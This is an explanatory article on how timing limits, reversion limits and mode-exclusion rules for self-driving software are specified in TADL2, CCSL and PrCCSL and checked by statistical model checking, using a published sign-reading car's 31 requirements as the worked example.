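# Timing and Driving-Mode Requirements for Self-Driving Software: How They Are Written and Checked

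## From camera to brakes: the pipeline, its timing and its driving modes

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) take readings many times a second, and programs turn those readings into commands for the brakes, steering and motor. The car and the traffic around it keep moving while the programs run, so a command that suited the scene when the camera captured it may be wrong by the time the brakes respond. Engineers therefore write requirements for when the software must act, as well as for what it must recognise and how it must drive.

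Other requirements concern driving modes. A driving mode, such as normal running or emergency stop, is a state of the software that determines which actions it may command. Fast computing does not make up for software that leaves an emergency stop too early or ends up in two conflicting modes at once.

### One pass through the pipeline

The perception-to-actuation pipeline is the series of steps from a sensor reading to a change in braking, steering or drive. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car with a camera.

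Delay begins before any driving software runs. A camera takes pictures at intervals, so a pedestrian can be on the road for most of an interval before appearing in one. The sensor then has to gather light, read out its pixels and send the image to the computer. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) estimated this camera delay at about 120 ms on a remotely driven research car by subtracting everything they could measure from the total. Tests with a similar camera wired straight to a computer roughly support the estimate, with minimum delays of about 100 ms.

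Recognition programs then pick out the pedestrian, estimate the distance and track the movement from frame to frame. This takes longer when the scene has more objects or the laser readings are denser, as Yano and Azumi (2026) point out in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, and when other programs running at the same time compete for processors and memory. Some newer systems combine recognition and planning in large neural networks. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that the stronger models that plan with the help of learned video prediction take 340 to 790 ms per decision. Their own system takes about 110 ms on one simulated driving benchmark because it runs the slow video model on a second graphics processor. In that test, each decision combines current camera images with a scene summary that is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old.

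Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns them into a steering angle and a brake force. A step can be slow even when its calculations are quick, because the programs have to pass data to one another. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a full-size car running Autoware, an open-source driving stack. The software took an average of 522 ms to get from sensor data to a driving decision: 91 ms for preparing the data, 31 ms for working out the car's position, 281 ms for perception and 119 ms for planning. Message passing took 369 ms of the total, including 112 of the 119 ms for planning. The slowest pass took 1,418 ms. These times exclude sensor capture and the actuators, the devices that move the brakes and steering.

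The command still has to cross the vehicle's internal network, and the hardware has to build up force. Yu, Hu and colleagues, in *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, measured about 1 ms for the network and 19 ms for the mechanics on small passenger vehicles limited to 20 mph (32 km/h). On Provost and colleagues' research car, the steering took roughly 270 ms to respond, a figure again calculated by subtraction. The two figures aren't directly comparable because steering and braking use different hardware, but they show why a designer can't rely on an actuator delay measured on another vehicle.

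The slowest step is sometimes an unexpected one. On the vehicles of Yu and colleagues, sensing made up nearly half of the computing delay and planning about 1%. On a miniature car, *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a median of 59.5 ms from image capture to motor signal, of which the neural network used 2.5 ms. Camera readout and Wi-Fi took most of the rest. The medians of the separate stages need not add up to the median of the total, which makes it harder to divide a time limit among stages using typical values.

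Last comes the motion of the vehicle itself. Hard braking from 50 km/h takes about two seconds, longer than all the computing before it.

### Timing terms on one timeline

In an invented example with round numbers, a car's camera takes a frame every 50 ms, and recognition is ready to run as soon as a frame exists. The control program runs on its own timer every 40 ms and reads the newest recognition result. It takes 10 ms to compute a command, and the brakes take another 20 ms to respond.

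| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The camera takes a frame of an empty road |
| 5 ms | A pedestrian steps out |
| 50 ms | The next frame shows the pedestrian; recognition is ready to run |
| 60 ms | Recognition starts, once another program has freed the processor |
| 95 ms | Recognition finishes |
| 120 ms | The control program starts and reads the result |
| 130 ms | The control program sends a brake command |
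| 150 ms | The brakes begin to slow the car |

The *period* is the interval between regular repetitions, which is 50 ms for the camera and 40 ms for control. Recognition ran for 35 ms this time. Its *worst-case execution time*, the longest it can run when nothing interrupts it, might be 40 ms. Its *response time*, from release (when it was ready to run) to completion, was 45 ms, including the wait for the processor. A *deadline* is the latest permitted completion time. If recognition has to finish before the next frame arrives at 100 ms, it met its deadline with 5 ms to spare.

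An *event chain* is a sequence of events in which each causes the next, here from frame to recognition result to brake command to braking. Engineers set a limit on the chain's *end-to-end latency*, which is meaningful only if they name the two events it is measured between. In this example, the figure is 80 ms from frame to brake command and 100 ms from frame to braking. Published figures use quite different endpoints. Yu and colleagues measure from sensing an object to standing still, whereas He and Shi start after capture and stop before the actuators.

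*Reaction time* is the time from an external event to the first output that takes it into account. The pedestrian stepped out at 5 ms and the brakes responded at 150 ms, so the reaction time was 145 ms, including 45 ms before any frame showed the pedestrian. *Data age* is how old the input behind an output is when the output occurs. When the brakes responded, the image used for the braking command was 100 ms old. One output can have several data ages. For example, a SWIFT decision uses both fresh images and a scene summary more than a second old.

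Reaction time can grow without any program running longer. Suppose recognition always takes 45 ms, and a pedestrian steps out just after the frame at 150 ms. The frame at 200 ms shows the pedestrian and recognition finishes at 245 ms, but control last read its input at 240 ms and won't read it again until 280 ms. The brakes respond at 310 ms, for a reaction time of 160 ms. Until then, the frame from 150 ms is the newest information behind the brakes, so if data age is counted until a newer command replaces the old one, the maximum data age is also 160 ms. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers the messaging framework under Autoware, describes a proof by Günzel and colleagues that the maximum reaction time and the maximum data age are equal once a system has warmed up.

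### A time limit is a distance limit

A car that travels at speed *v*, begins to brake after a delay *t* and then slows at a constant rate *a* covers the distance

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

before it stands still. The first term is the distance covered at full speed during the delay, and the second is the braking distance.

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m every second. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², a reasonable value for hard braking on a dry road, the braking distance is 13.8 m. A delay of 100 ms adds 1.4 m, bringing the total to 15.2 m. A delay of 400 ms adds 5.6 m, bringing it to 19.3 m, about a car's length more. If the pedestrian stands 15.2 m ahead, the car with the 100 ms delay just stops in time, while the car with the 400 ms delay reaches the pedestrian still moving at about 27 km/h.

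Yu and colleagues apply the same formula to their own vehicles, which typically travel at 5.6 m/s and brake at about 4 m/s², giving a braking distance of 4 m. The vehicle can stop for an object 5 m away at the average computing delay of 164 ms, but needs at least 8.3 m at the worst delay of 740 ms. Partly because of that gap, they added a shortcut that lets radar and sonar readings trigger the brakes without going through the main computer. It responds in as little as 30 ms, which reduces the required distance to 4.1 m.

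Solved for time, the formula gives the longest tolerable delay for an object at distance *D*: t ≤ (D − v²/(2a))/v. For the car at 50 km/h, the delay can be up to 448 ms if the pedestrian is 20 m away, but only 88 ms at 15 m. Below 13.8 m, the car cannot stop in time even with no delay. *COLA* (2023), a paper on the slowest responses of automated vehicles, found similar limits in experiments by increasing the delay of the control command until the car hit a suddenly braking vehicle 10 m ahead. The threshold was 411 ms at 35 km/h and 622 ms at 20 km/h. A requirement that sets a single limit in milliseconds therefore assumes a speed, a distance and a road surface, whether or not it states them.

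Software can compensate for some of the delay if it knows how long the delay is. *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes extrapolating a sensor value to the moment when the command will take effect. In its example, a car is approaching a rock at 25 m/s. If the last reading put the rock 75 m away and the brakes will respond 200 ms after that reading, the software should plan with a distance of 70 m. This works well for stationary objects but is less reliable for pedestrians, who may change direction.

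### Driving modes and three kinds of requirement

*Probabilistic Analysis of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (Kang, Mu and Huang, 2018) specifies a car that reads traffic signs, with modes for running automatically, accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right and stopping in an emergency. An event or condition, such as detecting an obstacle, triggers a transition from one mode to another. Many automated vehicles also have a mode for the minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, which the vehicle performs automatically when normal automated driving cannot safely continue.

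One kind of requirement limits latency, the time between two named events. The sign-reading car must start to brake within 200 ms of recognising a stop sign. This limit excludes recognition time, so a car that took two seconds to recognise the sign would still comply. Kang and colleagues cover recognition time with a separate rule, which allows 270 to 430 ms from the capture of a sign's image to the resulting change in speed or direction.

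A reversion limit is a minimum time, or a condition, before the vehicle may return from one mode to another. After the sign-reading car enters emergency stop, it must not return to automatic running within 500 ms. Without this limit, the car could release and reapply the brakes several times a second if its detector found an obstacle in one frame and lost it in the next. This car has a frame every 50 ms, so the limit spans ten frames. The delay does not show that the obstacle has gone, so a designer who wants that assurance has to add a condition, such as a clear road in every recent frame.

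An exclusion constraint forbids two events or two modes from occurring together. The sign-reading car, for example, must not be in accelerate mode while it brakes, and it must not accelerate or turn during an emergency. Such rules need to be written down, even if they look obvious, because driving software consists of many programs. If two programs keep separate records of the current mode, a late message can leave one commanding the brakes while the other still commands the motor. All three kinds of rule can also be written in formal notations that checking tools can process.

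The requirements conflict to some extent. A tight latency bound encourages the designer to make the car brake on a single doubtful frame, which causes more false alarms. Because of the reversion limit, each false alarm then keeps the car in emergency stop for at least half a second.

### What the different checks can establish

A proof over a model covers every behaviour that the model allows. Engineers describe the programs mathematically, with their periods and worst-case execution times, and either derive a bound or run a model checker, which explores every state the model can reach. The result depends on the model's accuracy, and execution times are hard to model accurately. Yano and Azumi argue that one fixed worst-case figure is too pessimistic on modern processors, while adding a margin to the longest measured time may still underestimate the true worst case. Analysing only the case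 in which every program takes its longest is also unsafe. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) explains that shorter execution times in other chains can lengthen the reaction time of the chain under study, because they can change which run of one program feeds which run of the next.

Statistical model checking also works on a model, but samples its behaviour. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes simulating a finite number of runs, then using a statistical test to infer whether they provide enough evidence that the model meets the requirement. Kang and colleagues checked their car this way. The method can handle models too large or too irregular for exhaustive search, but its results have a margin of error. Even if 1,000 runs contain no violation, the true rate could be as high as about 3 violations per 1,000 runs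 at 95% confidence, which is weak assurance for an emergency brake. The estimated probability also depends on the modeller's assumptions about how often obstacles appear and how execution times vary.

Delays can be measured on a running system without a model of the software. Provost and colleagues fixed motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's, put a light in front of the camera and a light detector on the operator's screen, and synchronised the clocks by GPS. Their setup was precise to about 4 ms, but the results still depend on the method. With an earlier sensor, the same group had measured a median steering delay of close to 800 ms. The new one gave 311 to 318 ms, mostly because it detects the start of the wheel's movement better. The car was also parked throughout, and a measurement only shows what happened under the test conditions. The worst possible delay may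 be longer than the longest one observed.

After a crash, investigators can often use software logs, video, recorded sensor data and physical damage to reconstruct when the software registered an obstacle, which mode it was in and when braking began. They may find that the software broke a rule, or that it followed every rule but a rule was bad or an important one was missing. Checking the software against its written requirements cannot reveal bad or missing rules. However, investigators cannot calculate a failure rate from a single crash, and the logs contain only what engineers had decided to record.

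A safety assurance argument, or safety case, is structured reasoning from such evidence to a claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the claim is that the car at 50 km/h stops short of any pedestrian who appears 20 m ahead. By the formula, the total delay must be below about 450 ms and the deceleration must be 7 m/s². Measurements and a proved bound might support the delay figure, and track tests might support the deceleration figure. The claim also depends on a dry road and on the recognition software detecting the pedestrian, which no timing check addresses. Yano and Azumi hold that rare missed time limits cannot be ruled out on present hardware, so the argument must also show that the car detects a coming miss early enough to start its minimal-risk manoeuvre, and that the manoeuvre will run on time when the normal software is already failing.

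## A sign-reading car: how 31 requirements are written

The complete list of requirements for the sign-reading car is public, which is rare. Kang and colleagues number them R1 to R31, state each in English and translate it into formal notation, so a reader can compare the English wording of a time limit with its formula.

The car's software model has four parts connected in sequence. *Camera* captures images and sends them to *SignRecognition*, which identifies the sign in each image, such as a speed limit or a turn arrow. *Controller* sends requests for torque, direction, gear and braking, based on the sign type and the car's current speed. *VehicleDynamic* represents the physical car, whose speed and direction change in response to those requests.

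Three more parts model the surroundings: random signs, random obstacles and the road's influence on speed. Controller receives obstacle information directly, as a ready-made signal that it reads every 40 ms. The list therefore sets no time limit for recognising an obstacle, although perception was the slowest stage in the Autoware car.

### EAST-ADL, TADL2 and CCSL

Kang and colleagues describe the car in EAST-ADL, an architecture description language for safety-critical car electronics. An EAST-ADL model consists of boxes that exchange data through ports. Engineers can describe the same system at several levels, from the features of the whole vehicle down to the software design. The language complements AUTOSAR, the car industry's software standard, which covers the implementation. Engineers need outside tools to analyse the behaviour of an EAST-ADL model.

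Its timing vocabulary comes from TADL2, the second version of the Timing Augmented Description Language. TIMMO-2-USE, a project whose partners included Volvo, Bosch and Continental, developed TADL2 between 2010 and 2012 from an earlier project's language. *Language syntax, semantics, metamodel V2* (Blom, Feng and colleagues, 2012) defines TADL2's constraints as conditions on events. An event is a distinct kind of change in the system, such as a signal arriving at a port, and each occurrence is essentially a timestamp. Most of the constraints limit the delay between two events, the repetition of one event, or the spread in time of a group of events.

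CCSL, the Clock Constraint Specification Language, appeared in an annex to MARTE, an extension of the widely used software diagram notation UML. The Object Management Group, which maintains UML, adopted MARTE because UML's own model of time was too simple for real-time systems. The annex explained CCSL's meaning only in English. André (2009), in *Syntax and Semantics of the Clock Constraint Specification Language (CCSL)*, supplied a mathematical definition that turns each constraint into a logical condition on what may happen next. *Tool Support for the Analysis of TADL2 Timing Constraints using TimeSquare* later used CCSL to give the TADL2 constraints a formal meaning. Kang and colleagues take the same approach and add probabilities.

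### Clocks, ticks and operators

In CCSL every event is a *clock*, and each occurrence of the event is a *tick*. Constraints specify which ticks must come before others, at the same time as them or at a different time. These clocks don't measure physical time by themselves, so Kang and colleagues define a clock called `ms` that ticks once per millisecond, and they measure every duration by counting its ticks. Two events within the same millisecond count as simultaneous.

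Some operators build a new clock from existing ones, and others state a relation that two clocks must satisfy.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `periodicOn ms period 50` | A new clock that ticks at every 50th tick of `ms` |
| `a delayFor 100 on ms` | A copy of `a` in which every tick comes 100 ms later |
| `Inf(a, b)`, infimum | A new clock whose first tick is the earlier of the two first ticks, whose second is the earlier of the two second ticks, and so on |
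| `Sup(a, b)`, supremum | The same with the later tick of each pair |
| `a ≡ b`, coincidence | `a` and `b` always tick together |
| `a ⊆ b`, subclock | Whenever `a` ticks, `b` ticks too |
| `a ≺ b`, precedence | The first tick of `a` comes before the first tick of `b`, the second before the second, and so on |
| `a ≼ b`, causality | Like precedence, but the two ticks may also coincide |
| `a # b`, exclusion | `a` and `b` never tick together |

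Suppose speed readings arrive at 3 and 45 ms, and sign types at 12 and 40 ms. The infimum of the two clocks ticks at 3 and 40 ms, and the supremum at 12 and 45 ms. The gap between supremum and infimum is the time between the two arrivals in each pair, which is 9 ms for the first pair and 5 ms for the second.

A time window needs two delayed copies of the input event. If an image reaches SignRecognition at 1,000 ms, a copy delayed by 100 ms ticks at 1,100 ms, and one delayed by 150 ms ticks at 1,150 ms. The output must come no earlier than the first copy and no later than the second, which is 100 to 150 ms after the image arrives.

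Precedence and causality match ticks by their number in the sequence, regardless of what caused them. TADL2's ordinary delay constraint accepts any response inside the window, while its strong version matches the seventh response to the seventh stimulus and allows no unmatched responses. A reaction constraint gives each stimulus a label, which Blom and colleagues call a colour, and matches it to the earliest response with the same label. If a program drops an image, matching by number pairs every later output with the wrong image.

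### Seven kinds of requirement

The 31 requirements fall into seven kinds. In the formulas below, the subscript *p* is the minimum probability with which the relation must hold.

| Kind | Requirements | Example in English | Example in clock notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | R1–R4 | R1: the camera captures an image every 50 ms | `cmrTrig ≡ₚ {periodicOn ms period 50}` |
| Execution | R5–R8 | R5: SignRecognition finishes within 100 to 150 ms | `{imIn delayFor 100 on ms} ≼ₚ signOut` and `signOut ≼ₚ {imIn delayFor 150 on ms}` |
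| Sporadic | R9–R12 | R9: after switching to emergency stop, the car does not return to automatic running within 500 ms | `{obstc delayFor 500 on ms} ≺ₚ veRun` |
| Synchronization | R13–R16 | R13: Controller's five inputs arrive within 40 ms of one another | `sup ≼ₚ {inf delayFor 40 on ms}` |
| End-to-end | R17–R23 | R17: the car's speed changes 150 to 250 ms after Controller receives the sign type | `{signIn delayFor 150 on ms} ≺ₚ spOut` and `spOut ≺ₚ {signIn delayFor 250 on ms}` |
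| Comparison | R24–R26 | R24: the time from Controller to VehicleDynamic is at most the sum of their worst-case execution times | `{signIn delayFor 250 on ms} ≼ₚ {signIn delayFor (Wctrl + Wvd) on ms}` |
| Exclusion | R27–R31 | R28: the car does not accelerate while it brakes | `veAcc #ₚ veBrake` |

The event `cmrTrig` occurs when the camera is triggered, `imIn` when an image arrives at SignRecognition, `signOut` when a sign type is output, and `signIn` when that sign type arrives at Controller. The event `obstc` occurs when an obstacle is detected, and `spOut` when the new speed leaves VehicleDynamic.

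**Periodic.** The camera triggers every 50 ms. The car runs sign recognition every 200 ms, looks for obstacles every 40 ms and updates its speed reading every 30 ms. Since 200 is a multiple of 50, Kang and colleagues also write R2, the sign-recognition requirement, as a subclock relation, `signTrig ⊆ₚ cmrTrig`. Recognition then starts only when the camera triggers, and it processes one image in four. TADL2's periodic constraint can include jitter, the permitted deviation from the exact period. R1 allows no jitter, so a camera that triggers one millisecond late violates it.

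**Execution.** TADL2's execution constraint excludes time spent interrupted. R5 covers all the time from input to output, including interruptions, so it limits response time.

In TADL2, a **sporadic** constraint applies to one irregular event and can set a minimum gap between successive occurrences. R9 to R12 instead set a gap between two different events, an obstacle and a return to driving, so *reversion limit* describes them better.

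**Synchronization.** R13 requires Controller's five inputs (speed, sign type, direction, gear and torque) to arrive within 40 ms of one another. Otherwise Controller might combine a new sign with an old speed. In the formula, `inf` and `sup` are the earliest and latest of the five arrival times. Controller's four outgoing requests must leave within 30 ms of one another (R14) and arrive at VehicleDynamic within 30 ms of one another (R15). R16 sets a 40 ms limit for VehicleDynamic's four outputs. The limit is much stricter in Blom and colleagues' example of a brake-by-wire system, where electronics replace the direct link between pedal and brakes. All four wheel brakes must act within 5 ms of one another.

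**End-to-end** requirements span several parts. R17 to R19 cover stretches of the pipeline, and R20 to R23 limit the time from recognising a particular sign to taking a particular action. The car must begin to turn within 500 ms of recognising a turn sign. R22 requires it to brake within 200 ms of recognising a stop sign, and R23 requires it to stand still within 3,000 ms.

A **comparison** relates two durations and involves no event of its own. According to Blom and colleagues, it is mainly used to state that the delays of the separate stages add up to less than the overall deadline. The formula for R24 reverses this comparison. It holds when the 250 ms limit is no larger than the sum of the worst-case execution times.

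### How the stages add up to 430 ms

Four execution requirements cover the steps from the camera trigger to a changed vehicle state, and three end-to-end requirements restate sums of their times. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h in each maximum time.

| Stretch | Requirement | Minimum | Maximum | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | R6 | 20 ms | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
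| SignRecognition | R5 | 100 ms | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Controller | R7 | 100 ms | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| VehicleDynamic | R8 | 50 ms | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Camera and SignRecognition | R18 | 120 ms | 180 ms | 2.5 m |
| Controller and VehicleDynamic | R17 | 150 ms | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| All four | R19 | 270 ms | 430 ms | 6.0 m |

The car can thus travel 6 m between photographing a sign and starting to change its speed or direction. It then needs more distance to complete the manoeuvre.

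The reason for the minimum values is less obvious. Taken literally, R7 forbids Controller to request braking 90 ms after it detects an obstacle, even though a request that early would be acceptable. Kang and colleagues do not explain the lower limits. They may be useful because software can compensate more easily for a delay with a narrow range than for one that varies freely, but an upper limit would be enough for an emergency brake.

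If every stage takes its maximum time, the total is exactly 430 ms, so any further delay between stages breaks R19. The brake-by-wire example instead starts with a total and divides it among the parts. It allows 180 to 200 ms from pressing the pedal to the action of the brakes, with 60% for the pedal sensor and central brake controller and 40% for the anti-lock function and brakes at the wheels. With a total of 200 ms, the shares are 120 and 80 ms. In the more detailed design, 20 ms of the first share is for reading sensors and 10 ms of the second is for the brake, which leaves 100 ms for the brake controller and 70 ms for the anti-lock function. TADL2 expresses these relations with variables, so changing the total also changes the time for each part.

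Simple addition also assumes that each stage starts as soon as the previous one finishes. The sign-reading car may not meet this assumption, depending on how one reads R2. Recognition starts at the same time as a camera trigger, but the image from that trigger is only ready 20 to 30 ms later. If recognition waits for that image, the sum is correct. If it immediately uses the newest finished image instead, that image comes from the previous trigger, 50 ms earlier. The worst case is then 50 + 150 + 150 + 100 = 450 ms, and the car breaks R19 even though every stage has met its own limit.

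R13 allows another wait, which the sum does not include. If Controller starts only when all five inputs are present, a sign type that arrives first may wait up to 40 ms for the other four.

R19 is also not a limit on reaction time, because its count starts at the camera trigger and only one image in four goes through recognition. If a sign comes into view just after one of those images is taken, the next image to go through recognition is taken almost 200 ms later. The reaction time can therefore reach about 630 ms without violating R1, R2 or R19, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 9 m.

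### Leaving emergency stop, and modes that exclude each other

R9 sets the 500 ms reversion limit for automatic running, and R10, R11 and R12 set the same limit for accelerating, turning left and turning right. In the English versions, the 500 ms starts when the car enters emergency stop, but in the formulas it starts slightly earlier, when the car detects the obstacle.

Half a second is short compared with a real stop. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h loses about 13 km/h in that time, so it is still travelling at about 37 km/h when R9 first permits it to resume automatic running. None of the four requirements adds a condition, such as a clear road or a standstill.

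TADL2 has a notion of modes, but a limited one. An engineer can attach a constraint to a mode, and the constraint then applies from each event that switches the mode on to the next event that switches it off. Blom and colleagues state that the language does not require modes to exclude one another. Kang and colleagues therefore added the exclusion constraint themselves, borrowing the relation from CCSL. They use it for five pairs:

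| Requirement | The car must not be | while it is |
|---|---|---|
| R27 | turning right | turning left |
| R28 | accelerating | braking |
| R29 | turning left | in emergency stop |
| R30 | turning right | in emergency stop |
| R31 | accelerating | in emergency stop |

No requirement on the list forbids emergency stop and automatic running at the same time, although this is an obvious conflict to rule out. R9 comes closest, but it covers only the first 500 ms. R29 and R30 forbid turning in an emergency, so the car cannot steer around the obstacle. This design decision may be sensible for a simple vehicle, because a swerve can lead into other traffic, but Kang and colleagues give no reasons for it. The symbol `#` only prevents two ticks from occurring in the same millisecond. Whether it keeps two lasting modes apart depends on how the model turns a mode into ticks.

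### Tolerating a bounded number of violations

A conventional deadline is hard: a single miss counts as a failure. Many functions, however, can tolerate an occasional miss. If one image out of twenty comes late, the car can still read the sign from the next. Engineers call a requirement *weakly hard* if it tolerates a bounded number of violations. TADL2 expresses this by requiring at least *m* out of any *k* consecutive occurrences to satisfy the constraint. With *m* = 9 and *k* = 10, at most one of any ten consecutive images may be late.

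PrCCSL, the probabilistic extension of CCSL, replaces the two numbers with the threshold *p*. Formally,

M ⊨ a ~ₚ b if and only if Pr(a ~ b) ≥ p,

where M is the model of the system and ~ stands for any of the five relations: subclock, coincidence, precedence, causality and exclusion. The model satisfies the requirement if the relation holds with a probability of at least *p*. In their checks, Kang and colleagues set *p* to 0.95.

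The definition does not specify what to count when calculating the probability. Kang and colleagues use the share of simulated runs in which the relation holds at every step. Kang and Huang (2018), in *Formal Specification & Analysis of Autonomous Systems in PrCCSL/Simulink Design Verifier*, apply the same notation to the same 31 requirements but count ticks within an execution.

The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose each of 100 runs contains 60 camera triggers, one of which is late. Every run then contains a violation, so the probability by runs is zero. If we count ticks instead, the late trigger produces two faulty steps, one where the camera should have ticked and one where it did. The other 59 of 61 steps (97%) are correct, which is enough to pass at *p* = 0.95.

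Neither version preserves the guarantee that TADL2 expresses with *m* and *k*. Over 100 images, a tick-based threshold of 0.9 permits ten misses in a row, which leaves the car without a new image for half a second. The run-based version doesn't limit the number of violations in a failed run, because a run with one violation counts the same as a run with hundreds. An engineer who needs to exclude long gaps therefore has to keep both numbers.

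Tolerance also suits some requirements better than others. Kang and colleagues justify it for cases where a violation has negligible consequences. A late camera image fits that description well enough, but they attach *p* to all 31 requirements, including the rule against accelerating while braking, where the consequences of a 5% allowance hardly seem negligible. A designer could set *p* = 1 for such rules in this notation, although no finite number of simulations can confirm that a rule holds with probability 1.

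PrCCSL has another limit, which its developers acknowledge. It describes when events happen but not the vehicle's continuous motion between them, so it can express a time of 430 ms but not a distance of 6 m. *Formal Verification of Dynamic and Stochastic Behaviors for Automotive Systems* (2019) introduces an extended version, PrCCSL*, for motion that engineers model with differential equations.

### Where the English and the formulas differ

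Two requirements have one number in the sentence and another in the formula.

| Requirement | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R15: Controller's four requests arrive at VehicleDynamic close together | within 30 ms | within 40 ms |
| R22: the car starts to brake after recognising a stop sign | within 200 ms | within 500 ms |

Both look like copying errors. The requirement after R15 has a limit of 40 ms, and the two before R22 have limits of 500 ms. Kang and Huang repeat both mismatches. Their English version of R22 also adds a third number, giving 200 ms in one half of the sentence and 20 ms in the other.

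At 50 km/h, a car covers 2.8 m in 200 ms and 6.9 m in 500 ms. If it starts to brake after 400 ms, it meets the 500 ms limit in the formula but not the 200 ms limit in the sentence. A checking tool uses only the formula, so it would report that the car meets R22. A reader who then looked up R22 in the list would conclude that the car starts to brake within 200 ms.

This is a failure of traceability, the ability to follow a requirement from its original wording through the formula and the model to the result, and back. Better proofs or more simulations cannot fix it, because the error was made before checking began. The error can also spread, since any tool that receives the formula for R22 will also use the 500 ms. Kang and Huang translate the notation into models for another checking tool, and *SMT-based Probabilistic Analysis of Timing Constraints in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang and Kang,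 2019) encodes PrCCSL constraints for a solver that tests logical formulas. One remedy is to store each limit once, as a named TADL2 variable, and generate both the sentence and the formula from it, because otherwise someone has to compare the two by hand.

It is also unclear which number fits the design, because the event's name, `startBrake`, could refer to either of two moments. If it means the moment Controller sends its request, at most 150 ms after receiving the sign, the car meets both the 200 ms limit in the sentence and the 500 ms limit in the formula. If it means the moment the car's speed first changes, the delay can reach 250 ms, the most that Controller and VehicleDynamic may take together. The car would then meet the 500 ms limit but could miss the 200 ms one, even with all parts keeping to their own limits.

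A smaller difference affects R17 to R19. The English ranges include their end points, but the formulas use strict precedence, which excludes them. If each of the four stages takes its permitted maximum, the total is exactly 430 ms, which satisfies the English sentence but violates the formula. The execution requirements instead use causality, which allows the end points.

### Where the numbers come from

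In a safety-critical project, engineers usually derive such limits from a hazard analysis, which lists what can go wrong in each situation and how serious the result would be. Kang and colleagues present no hazard analysis. They use the car as a running example for their notation, so its numbers are best read as illustrations.

An earlier version of the case study supports this reading. *Model-based Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Vehicle System* (Kang, Mu and colleagues, 2018) describes a small robot car with four motors and a 640 by 480 pixel camera. The car takes a picture about every 700 ms, compared with every 50 ms in the later version. Recognition may take 200 to 400 ms instead of 100 to 150 ms. After detecting a stop sign, the car must stand still within 1,200 ms instead of 3,000 ms.

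Some of those numbers are inconsistent. In the robot's requirements, any speed below 70 m/s (252 km/h) counts as low. The model slows the wheels at 8 m/s², so the vehicle can lose at most 9.6 m/s (35 km/h) within the 1,200 ms stopping limit. It could therefore stop in time only from speeds up to 9.6 m/s, a small part of the low range.

The later limit of 3,000 ms is more plausible for a road car, but whether a car can meet it also depends on its speed, which the requirement leaves out. If the brakes take effect 200 ms after the car recognises the sign, stopping within the limit from 50 km/h requires an average deceleration of 5 m/s², which is firm braking. From 100 km/h it requires 9.9 m/s², about as much as good tyres can deliver on a dry road.

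## The sign-reading car: how the requirements were checked

Kang and colleagues checked the sign-reading car by random simulation and reported that it meets all 31 requirements. Kang and Huang reached the same conclusion with a proof tool. Both tools worked on models of the car, so the results depend on how accurately the clock constraints were translated into queries and how much driving was simulated for each answer.

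### From clocks to automata

The simulation tool is UPPAAL-SMC, the statistical version of the UPPAAL model checker from the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg. Its models consist of stochastic timed automata. A timed automaton is a state machine with stopwatches that determine how long it may stay in a state and when it may move to the next. In a stochastic one, the delays and moves are random within those limits, so simulated runs vary. The automata run in parallel and send each other signals.

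Kang and colleagues turn the parts of the car, its surroundings and the clock constraints into automata. The automaton for `ms` has a single state and a stopwatch that restarts whenever it reaches 1, so it ticks once per millisecond.

Another automaton keeps two variables for each event. The flag `t` is 1 from the moment the event occurs until the next whole millisecond, and the history `h` counts past occurrences. If an event occurs at 1.5 ms, `t` is 1 until 2 ms, when `h` goes up by one.

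The operators that create new clocks are also translated into automata. The automaton for `periodicOn` counts ticks of `ms`. For `delayFor`, each event starts its own small automaton, which waits for the delay to end and then ticks. Earlier translations used one automaton for all events and lost any event that arrived before the previous delay had ended. This would be a serious flaw for R19, where the camera triggers every 50 ms and the delay is 430 ms, so up to nine delays run at once.

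### Three queries in words

R27 forbids turning left and right at the same time, and has the simplest query of the three:

```
Pr[<=3000]([] !(tRight == 1 && tLeft == 1)) >= 0.95
```

`Pr[<=3000]` is a probability over runs of 3,000 ms, and `[]` means "at every moment of the run". The formula means that, with a probability of at least 0.95, the flags for turning right and turning left are never both 1 during a run.

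R17 allows 150 to 250 ms from the arrival of a sign type at Controller to the new speed. It needs two delayed copies of the arrival event, `Lower` after 150 ms and `Upper` after 250 ms, and two queries:

```
Pr[<=3000]([] hLower >= hSpeed && (hLower == hSpeed imply tSpeed == 0)) >= 0.95
Pr[<=3000]([] hSpeed >= hUpper && (hSpeed == hUpper imply tUpper == 0)) >= 0.95
```

The first query requires that there have never been more speed changes than expired 150 ms delays, and that no speed change occurs while the two counts are equal. If the speed changes after only 140 ms, the counts are equal and `tSpeed` is 1, which violates the query. The second query checks the upper limit in the same way, requiring that whenever a 250 ms delay expires, the matching speed change has already happened.

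R9 bars the return to automatic running within 500 ms of an emergency stop:

```
Pr[<=3000]([] hv <= ho && (hv == ho imply tva == 0)) >= 0.95
```

Kang and colleagues define `ho` as the number of obstacles so far, `hv` as the number of times the car has started to move, and `tva` as the flag for starting. In words, the car has never started more often than obstacles have appeared, and it does not start while the two counts are equal.

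The clock formula for R9 uses a copy of the obstacle event delayed by 500 ms, but the printed query omits the delay and uses `ho`, which counts the obstacles themselves. If the tool ran the query in this form, a car that resumed 10 ms after meeting an obstacle would pass. This may be only a slip in the notation, because the queries for R17 do use delayed copies, but the queries for R10 to R12 also contain `ho`.

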